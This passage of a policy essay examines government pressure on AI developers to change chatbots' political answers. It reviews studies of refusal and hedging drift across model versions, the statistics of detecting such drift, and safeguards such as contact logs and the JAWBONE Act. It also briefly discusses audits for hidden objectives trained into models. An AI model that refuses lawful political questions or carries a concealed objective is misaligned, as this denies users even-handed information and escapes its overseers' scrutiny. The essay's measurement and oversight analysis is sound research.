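Some of Grok's changes did not show up in its prompts. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals counted as neutral, the average answer on abortion moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged below 5. Both versions gave conservatives conservative answers. Timoneda notes that the data show a change but "not why",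 and that nobody can query Grok 3 any longer.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, shows how often a service can change without a clear announcement. Twice a day for 30 days, from September 13, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by recent presidents from −5 to +5. Three changes stood out:

- Mistral's scores became milder and its comments about three times longer after the company merged two chat interfaces.
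- Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff on six days and judged hypothetical reforms differently on those days, which suggests that Anthropic was serving another model or configuration under the same name.
- Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, then returned to normal.

Vasilyev could not explain the change in Opus 5. Anthropic's published prompt had stayed the same, and the model gave the same knowledge cutoff throughout. The scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, Democratic and Republican. This looks more like general caution than protection of one side, although the timing, a few weeks before the midterm elections, might suggest political pressure.

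*Changing Tunes* covers 36 weeks of political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It reports more hedging and a small drift to the right, often at new releases. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Both findings may be right if the drift was too small for a quiz to detect. A drift across three companies could be the result of pressure from an administration that complains about left-leaning models, but it could also result from the companies measuring a leftward slant and trying to correct it.

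Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe AI Watchman, a system that asks models about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose and returned to their earlier level a week later. Metaxa and Engler think such changes may reflect company policy but acknowledge that they cannot prove this from the data. Because the system tracks hundreds of topics, some changes will coincide with political events by chance.

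### Detecting a doubling of refusals

Suppose a model refuses 4 percent of prompts that criticise a particular official, and its next version refuses 8 percent. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)²

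The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 sets the probability of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the two refusal counts vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the change in refusal rate. This gives 7.84 × 0.112 ÷ 0.0016, or about 550 prompts per version. On average, the old version would refuse 22 of them and the new one 44.

With only 100 prompts per version, the researcher would detect the doubling about a fifth of the time. Detecting a rise from 4 to 5 percent would take about 6,700 prompts per version. The formula also assumes that each prompt is independent, so the researcher needs 550 different prompts, not one prompt repeated 550 times. Wording matters a great deal. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88 percent of the variation in their neutral passages arose between prompts on the same topic, in the same language, to the same model.

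These 550 prompts can show that refusals rose, but not whether the model is protecting the official. To test this, the researcher writes a second version of each prompt that criticises the official's main opponent in the same words. A larger rise in refusals for the official than for the opponent suggests protection, while a similar rise for both may mean the model has become more reluctant to criticise politicians in general.

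| Refusals to criticise the official | Refusals to criticise the opponent | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | 4% to 8% | The model became more cautious about criticising politicians |
| 4% to 8% | 4% to 4% | The model began to favour the official |
| 4% to 8% | 8% to 8% | The model stopped favouring the opponent |

The researcher has to compare the two rises directly. Suppose refusals rise from 22 to 44 for the official and from 22 to 33 for the opponent. Only the official's rise would be statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two rises could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent probability of detecting the one-sided pattern in the table's second row, the researcher needs about 930 prompts per politician for each version, or roughly 3,700 answers in all. With 550 in each group, that probability falls to a little under 60 percent.

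Recording the model's responses to both versions in each pair also helps to separate caution from favouritism. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which presents models with legally equivalent scenarios about different countries, reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B often refused both versions but refused one and not the other in just 3.8 percent of pairs. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on Chinese models, changing only the country in a request.

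Politicians are harder to swap in mirror prompts than countries are. If a court has convicted only one of two politicians of fraud, calling that one a fraudster is accurate but calling the other one a fraudster may be defamatory, so a careful model should treat the two prompts differently. Mirror prompts work best for criticism that could apply equally to either politician, such as an attack on a tax plan.

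### Changes confined to rare topics

Broad tests can miss a narrow change. Anthropic's set has an average of nine pairs per topic. If a perfectly even-handed model became completely one-sided on a single topic, its overall score would fall by less than one percentage point. That drop is smaller than the difference between the scores of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

Checking every topic separately makes false alarms more likely. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated topics at the 5 percent level has about a 64 percent chance of at least one. It is better to choose the topic in advance, or to repeat any suspicious result with new prompts. But an outsider who doesn't know what an official complained about can't know which topic to choose.

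Researchers have studied a related problem by training a hidden objective into a model and asking auditors to find it. Auditors have generally succeeded more often when they could search the training data or examine the model's internal workings than when they could only question it. Outsiders can usually only question a commercial model. They also start with less information, because the auditors had reason to think there was something to find.

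### From a change to its cause

A one-sided rise in refusals would be more suspicious if it concerned one official, appeared in a new release and did not appear in rival companies' models. That pattern would justify asking the developer for an explanation, but it could have causes other than government pressure. A retrained classifier might have learned to associate the official's name with threats, or the company might have reacted to a lawsuit or an executive's own politics. A change in web search results can also alter answers without any change to the model.

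Tests of a model's output, including those behind CAISI's DeepSeek scores, cannot show who asked for a change. Even a successful audit for a hidden objective identifies the tendency but not its source. In a staged exercise, the organisers know the source because they introduced the tendency themselves.

In court, a refusal count would be only part of the evidence needed to link a particular official's pressure to a particular restriction, as *Murthy* required. It could show roughly when a model changed and on what subject, which would help an investigator decide whose messages to read. Internal messages may be the most useful evidence, as they were in the payday lending case. A developer's training records might also show who proposed a new rule, but not if the engineer recorded only that the old answer had seemed unbalanced.

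## Safeguards that separate security review from viewpoint steering

Output tests cannot show who wanted a change, so most proposed safeguards deal with contact between officials and developers. Many come from the older disputes over films, cryptography papers, banks and social media. Agencies could adopt several without new legislation. Before the Supreme Court decided *Murthy*, for example, the FBI told agents to make clear to platforms that they were offering information and advice rather than giving orders. Lakier doubts that such voluntary guidelines will always survive a change of administration.

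### Rules for the test itself

A tester who comments on an answer about immigration may believe that checking for political slant is part of the job, and the developer may not know whether it is. A published list of the dangers that testers examine would settle the question for both. Britain's defence notices work in a similar way. In June 2026, the Cato Institute proposed something close to this for AI when it urged Congress to keep federal standards content-neutral and confined to a limited list of catastrophic harms.

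The White House's August framework would have been a natural place to list the risks that safety testing covers, but it reportedly does not clearly define "national security risks". If officials had published a definition limited to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the safeguards against them, a developer who was asked about its model's view of a war could have cited it to show that the question was out of scope. The list should also explicitly exclude opinions, because China's written scope includes them. The main drawback of a list is that it may omit a danger nobody foresaw. Officials could add that danger in writing, which is slower than raising it on a call but lets outsiders see that the scope has grown.

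Testers have more influence over a model's opinions if they can propose the answer they want. The American and British institutes avoided this in their 2024 reports by saying that they were not trying to determine what models should refuse. Under a firmer rule, testers would report the prompt, the answer and how often it recurs, and let the developer decide what to do about it. Under a similar rule, FDIC officials writing to the Chicago-area bank in 2013 could have reported that it had an unusual number of returned payments and reasonable fraud controls, but not that it should drop its payday lender.

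This restriction is awkward when a tester knows the best fix. Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5 while "working closely with the government", and a ban on all suggestions would probably have slowed that work. An exception for technical fixes would be reasonable if it applied only to dangers on the published list.

Officials can also hold a company they dislike to a standard that its rivals do not meet. Written reasons make this harder to hide, especially if they include results from the same test on competing models. After the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic had to make that comparison itself. The idea of written reasons goes back at least to the 1981 cryptography scheme, in which the NSA was to explain its objections as far as secrecy allowed.

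If the Commerce Department had been required to publish such a comparison, it would have had to explain why it restricted one company's models and left the others on sale. It might have had a good answer, since a bypass that works for a routine task may later work for a dangerous one. Comparisons take time, and officials should not have to wait for one in an emergency. A rule could let them act first and give reasons within a few days.

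The fourth rule would set a deadline. Justice Brennan required film censors to either approve a film or go to court within a brief fixed period, and order 14409 includes only the fixed period. A stronger version would let the developer release its model after 30 days and forbid agencies to treat the release as a failure to cooperate. A similar rule would have helped the banks that waited months for the FDIC to answer them about cryptocurrency. It would not have helped OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to the public only 13 days after starting the limited preview. A deadline would also cut short some useful testing, and it would not stop an official from asking on the second day for the developer to change the model's answers.

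### Records of contacts and changes

Civil liberties groups responded to the social media disputes by drafting legislation that would require federal officials to disclose their contacts with platforms, including what they asked a company to do about users' speech and why. House Republicans introduced a related bill in 2023 that would have sent such details to congressional committees. Lakier supports disclosure but would extend it to state officials and to contacts with other kinds of companies.

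If agencies had been required to log their contacts and report them every 120 days, as a current Senate bill proposes, the White House's March 2021 emails to Facebook would have had to be reported by July. The pressure was then at its height, and the lawsuit that exposed the emails was still a long way off. However, engineers and testers may speak less frankly if they expect outsiders to read a summary of what they said. Publishing the entries only after a model's release would help, because nobody could then use them to attack a product that is still being repaired.

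Lakier also suggests making companies disclose the pressure they receive. She compares this to the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which imposed reporting duties on corporations to combat fraud and corruption. An AI developer could publish the changes it made to a model's behaviour between government testing and release, and say which ones followed an official's comment. The federal purchasing memo already allows agencies to ask vendors about changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and agencies could also ask about changes made to satisfy their own government.

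For GPT-5.6, even a count by subject of the "many changes" Sam Altman mentioned would have shown whether they all concerned security. But attackers could use a detailed list to learn which safeguards had recently been weak, and a company could describe a political change as an improvement in tone. Researchers could catch some misleading descriptions by asking successive versions of the model the same questions.

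Companies can also protect themselves without a law. Lakier recommends internal limits on who may act on officials' advice. For example, a developer might require its engineers to send every comment from officials to one team, so that nobody quietly changes the model's answers after a call.

### Who does the testing

Companies could more easily ignore a tester's mild comment if testers were kept apart from officials who control contracts or exports. The Pentagon already had a similar rule for supply chain risk assessments, but Emil Michael assessed Anthropic while negotiating its contract. If the department had followed its rule, it might still have distrusted Anthropic, but its reasons would not have come from the official negotiating with the company.

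Separation in AI testing would mean that purchasing and export officials stay out of test meetings and that testers don't carry messages for them. This would be hard to achieve while the testers work for the Commerce Department, and harder if their senior staff report to the White House. Separation could also make the testers' findings easier to ignore, as seems to have happened when officials restricted Fable 5. Formal written reports would partly solve that problem.

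Lakier would go further and limit officials' discretion to harm companies. She cites Judge Bazelon, who concluded after years of hearing FCC cases that the agency's largely uncontrolled discretion was the main problem. The Cato Institute similarly wants Congress to restrict the export controls, tariffs and emergency powers that a president could use against AI developers. Such limits would address the source of the pressure, but they would also slow action in a real emergency.

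A second, independent tester could expose a weak or exaggerated finding. Britain's institute has sometimes filled this role. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), several newer arrangements could supply other second testers. Under the September accord, an independent committee will review the outside auditors' findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to their systems, and California passed laws to certify independent evaluators and register auditors.

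An outside team could have checked Amazon's report on Fable 5 within days and told officials whether weaker models did the same thing. But a second reviewer is useful only if the official who wants a particular result does not choose the reviewer, as the dispute over John Bolton's memoir suggests. Each additional team with access to an unreleased model also increases the chance of a leak.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

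Inspectors general can read internal messages, which are usually the best evidence of why an official said something. The FDIC's inspector general found the emails about the payday lender this way, but reported in 2015, two years after the bank had given in. If staff had had a protected way to report concerns, an examiner might have questioned the campaign in February 2013, and investigators could have reached the bank while it was still resisting.

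Whistleblower protection would have to cover company engineers as well as government testers, since either might be the only other person on a call when an official applies pressure. Managers at AI companies may not want to hear their staff's concerns. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. But complaints can be mistaken or malicious, and an investigation may spread secrets to people who do not need them. Inspectors general also depend on the executive branch, and a president can remove them.

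### The JAWBONE Act

Lakier wants Congress to let people claim damages from federal officials who violate the First Amendment. In June 2026 US Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which would allow such claims for jawboning. The bill would forbid federal agencies and employees to coerce broadcasters, online platforms or AI providers into changing lawful expression. Coercion would include taking "a harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threatening one or implying that one is possible. Unsuccessful attempts would also be illegal. The ban would not cover state officials such as Missouri's attorney general.

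The bill lists eight factors for deciding whether an official coerced someone. Three of them repeat questions that courts already ask. A judge would also consider whether the message:

- was private or public
- included a disclaimer of legal force
- contained facts the recipient could use
- was meant to help the recipient obey existing law
- led the recipient to act against its own policies

For AI, the ban covers pressure to add, alter or remove information that a system generates. For social media, it also covers pressure to change a moderation policy. The AI definition has no matching clause, so an official who asked a developer to rewrite its published principles might argue that the ban did not apply. That argument should fail if the official wanted the new principles to change the model's answers, but Congress could easily close the gap.

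The bill exempts warrants, lawful investigations, law enforcement and instructions about an agency's own use of a system. The government would have to prove that an exemption applied. Officials could not excuse every threat by opening an investigation, because the investigation would have to comply with the First Amendment. This condition matters because officials sometimes follow a complaint about speech with formal action. In April 2026, a day after President Trump urged ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel, the FCC ordered early licence reviews of the network's eight stations (Shepardson, 2026, *US Senate panel approves bill to bar government officials from pressuring networks*). The agency had not ordered such an early review in more than 50 years.

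People who won a case could recover compensation and legal costs, but not punitive damages. The government would normally pay, unless a court found that the employee had acted wilfully and wantonly. If the government tried to have a case dismissed for lack of standing, the judge could give the plaintiff 30 days to gather evidence on that issue, and could extend that by another 30.

These provisions would remove some, but probably not all, of the obstacles that defeated Jill Hines in *Murthy*. She could have sought compensation for the Facebook group she lost, so she would not have needed to prove that the pressure was continuing. But Congress can't abolish the constitutional requirement that plaintiffs connect their injury to the defendant, which Hines could not meet. An AI developer would have a much easier case. Lakier reads *Murthy* as allowing a company that officials directly threatened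 to sue without proving that the threat changed anything, because the threat to its editorial independence is already an injury.

Developers may still prefer not to sue a government that can investigate them or block their mergers. The US Senate bill would therefore let them file a complaint through a public website. The White House science office would have 15 days to forward a valid complaint to the agency's inspector general and to senior members of two congressional committees. The bill would allow companies to complain "without retaliation", but it sets no penalty for an official who retaliates.

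The same office would publish summaries of officials' contacts with companies, including spoken ones, and identify every express or implied request to change content. It could withhold anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act and would leave out classified information. An official's remark about immigration is not classified just because it was made in a secure room, but someone would have to separate it from the classified parts of the conversation.

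The people who would run the log are an odd choice for AI because their own offices deal with AI companies. NIST, which houses the government's AI testers, would write the rules for keeping the log. The president's science adviser, whose office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, would run the website. Inspectors general would check every two years whether agencies had left out contacts they should have logged.

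The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on September 16, 2026, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that the committee also narrowed the exemption for investigations and law enforcement from state and federal law to federal law only. The bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) urged the Senate to act quickly.

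Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, supported a remedy for censored speakers but wanted to remove the bill's references to communications with AI providers. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. No federal AI standard covers that request, so she feared that the exemption for law enforcement would not apply and that the company could sue the employee. Cruz disputed this reading but agreed to work with her on how the bill treats AI. The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject her amendment, which would also have removed the public log.

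Cantwell's example overstates the danger, since the bill prohibits coercion rather than requests and protects only lawful expression. But an employee of a powerful department could not be sure that a company wouldn't take a request as a threat, and might keep quiet about a real hazard. Congress could reassure testers by exempting findings about dangers on a published list. It should not exempt everything officials call national security, because they could then apply that label to political opinions.

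Cruz also promised the committee a later vote on a bill by Senator Eric Schmitt. The bill would remove Section 230 protection from platforms that made content decisions because of government communications, with exceptions for legitimate law enforcement and national security. This would give platforms a reason to refuse officials, but it would punish the company that gave in rather than the official who pressured it. The bill would probably have little effect on chatbots, because Section 230 may not cover their output.

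### Bills on the testing centre

In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the AI testing centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A limit on the centre's scope and a ban on viewpoint requests would last longest in a statute, because a new director or president could not quietly remove them.

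Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also released a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Cato Institute notes that its section on free expression would only require the Commerce Secretary to study jawboning and possible remedies. Elsewhere, the draft would give the centre considerable influence by having it license the private organisations that audit leading developers. Companies could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for knowingly misleading statements about their risk management. Cato worries that auditors with a reason to be strict would push developers to block lawful speech that merely looked risky. An auditor that needs the centre's licence would also be a poor check on the centre's own work.

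Other members of Congress want stronger powers over AI. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Cantwell has her own plan for catastrophic risks, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360). Eleven AI bills left House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

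### Three requests in one meeting

Suppose a developer meets government testers twelve days before it plans to release a model. The model gave usable steps for making a nerve agent in 7 of 200 attempts, so a Commerce Department official asks for a stronger weapons filter. He would also like the model to answer fewer questions about a protest movement that opposes the president's immigration policy. Finally, he wants more "balance" in how the model responds to a claim that the last election was rigged, because its answers include the fact that courts rejected the claim for lack of evidence. He is polite and mentions no penalty.

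The factors in *NRA v. Vullo* barely distinguish these requests. The same official makes all of them in the same tone, and his department has the same power over exports. A judge would probably find no coercion unless the company had further reason to perceive a threat, such as a recent order against a rival that had refused.

The official might also say that agreeing to everything would "help with the timeline." For the weapons filter, this is ordinary security work, since the government has good reason to want the gap closed before release and the First Amendment is unlikely to protect working instructions for a nerve agent. For the protest answers, he is offering a benefit in exchange for limiting lawful speech, which *Vullo* forbids.

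The election request would add speech rather than remove it. Lakier argues that officials may not use threats or benefits to add speech either, because they generally cannot compel speech by law and promoting one voice usually makes another less prominent. She warns that such cases are harder to bring, since nobody has lost a platform. The developer itself would probably have to sue.

The additional factors in the JAWBONE Act distinguish the requests better. All the requests were private and came without a disclaimer. But a stronger weapons filter fits the developer's own safety policy, while refusing to answer lawful questions about one protest movement would break any promise to treat political subjects even-handedly.

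A published scope would make the difference clear during the meeting, because its list of dangers would include the nerve agent but not the other two subjects. Under the rule against proposed wording, the official could present only the evidence behind the weapons request, 7 successes in 200 attempts, and the developer could choose between a new filter and more training. A comparison with rival models would show whether the gap was unusual. The official would have no security finding to report about the protest movement unless testers found, for example, that the model helped protesters plan arson. Testers should report such a finding and run the same test for other movements. If the model had misdescribed a court ruling on the election, the official could send the developer the judgment without asking for a different conclusion.

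If the official made all three requests anyway, the log would record them, with the chemical details withheld, and the public could read the entries after the model's release. The developer's list of changes would show which requests it had granted, and researchers could ask the old and new versions matching questions about another protest movement. An enforceable deadline would allow the developer to repair the weapons filter, ignore the other requests and release the model. It would be more likely to do so if the official had no connection to the people who control exports.

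### Objections to the safeguards

In his 2011 essay *Agency Threats*, Columbia law professor Tim Wu argued that informal threats such as warning letters can work better than formal rules when an industry is changing quickly and its regulators do not yet understand the facts. A rule written too early may be wrong and hard to replace. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in a settled industry. AI is highly unsettled, and a testing centre that had to write a regulation before mentioning a new kind of attack would often be too late.

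Wu's argument is persuasive for security findings, where officials may learn more and later adopt a proper rule, but it doesn't apply to political opinions. Better evidence will not entitle a regulator to decide how favourably a model should describe a protest movement, so an informal threat on that subject is not a temporary substitute for a lawful rule. The proposed safeguards still let testers report a new danger informally, as long as they record the contact.

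A log could also help attackers. They could learn where to look from an entry stating that testers found a gap in a specific biological safeguard, even if it omitted the prompt that worked. Delaying publication helps only if the developer has fixed the gap and nobody still runs the old version. Redaction is therefore necessary, but officials could also use it to hide a political request. To limit this, the log could always name the general subject of a request, such as "chemical weapons" or "domestic politics", and withhold only the technical details. An independent reviewer would have to check some of the redacted entries.

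Other critics object to voluntary testing itself and would prefer binding rules. A developer can appeal a formal refusal but not a hint. Anthropic wants the rules for government involvement in AI releases "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to leading developers. Mark and Scher examine a licensing system modelled partly on the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They think it would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if it included enough procedural protection, but that Congress would have to authorise it clearly. They also warn that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

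Binding rules would improve the handling of cases like Fable 5 because officials would have to apply a stated standard, but the rules would not end informal pressure. Bank regulation is binding and detailed, yet examiners still used phone calls to get banks to do things the rules did not require. A remark from an official who can refuse a licence would be more intimidating than the same remark from today's testers. A licensing system would therefore need a limited scope, a log and separate testers even more than the voluntary system does.

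*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) warns that a government which starts by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons may end by asking a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy." Loesel points to China, where he says a light registration requirement became a licensing system. He still supports voluntary testing by CAISI, but someone who took his argument further could conclude that government should leave all testing to private evaluators.

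Ending government tests would remove one private setting in which officials can comment on a model, but it would not reduce their power over developers. Bailey, Senator Blackburn and the president all objected to models' opinions without testing anything. The public would also lose testers with access to classified knowledge of weapons and attacks, which is a lot to give up to prevent requests to change a model's views that nobody has yet shown a tester making.

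### Ranking the safeguards

The hardest case to catch is a mild, private remark followed by a small change in the model. The table ranks the safeguards by how much they would help in that case.

| Rank | Safeguard | What it would prevent or reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published scope limited to named dangers | Comments on opinions that either side might mistake for part of the test | Opinions that officials describe as a security risk |
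| 2 | Log of official contacts | Private requests, including spoken ones | Remarks that nobody records |
| 3 | Testers kept apart from officials with power | Fear that a tester speaks for those officials | Direct calls from those officials |
| 4 | Company disclosure of later changes | Changes that followed an unrecorded remark | Changes with a misleading label |
| 5 | Findings without requested wording | Requests for a particular answer | Findings chosen to suggest that answer |
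| 6 | Inspectors general and whistleblower protection | Motives recorded in internal messages | Remarks that nobody reports or writes down |
| 7 | Written reasons with a comparison to rivals | Unequal treatment of one company | Remarks that never become formal findings |
| 8 | Right to sue | Threats and offers that leave evidence | Pressure on companies that would rather comply |
| 9 | Second, independent tester | Weak or exaggerated security findings | Conversations outside the tests |
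| 10 | Fixed period for review | Delay used as leverage | Requests made before the deadline |

The safeguards would rank differently against an open threat like Brendan Carr's remarks about Jimmy Kimmel. The right to sue would rank near the top, because the target could use the official's own words as evidence. A published scope would do little to restrain an official who was willing to ignore it in public.

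The two highest-ranked safeguards, a published scope and a log, work much better together. Without a published scope, a log entry about immigration shows only that somebody raised the subject, and the official can say it was part of the review. The log is needed because people outside the meeting would not otherwise know that the official had gone beyond the scope.
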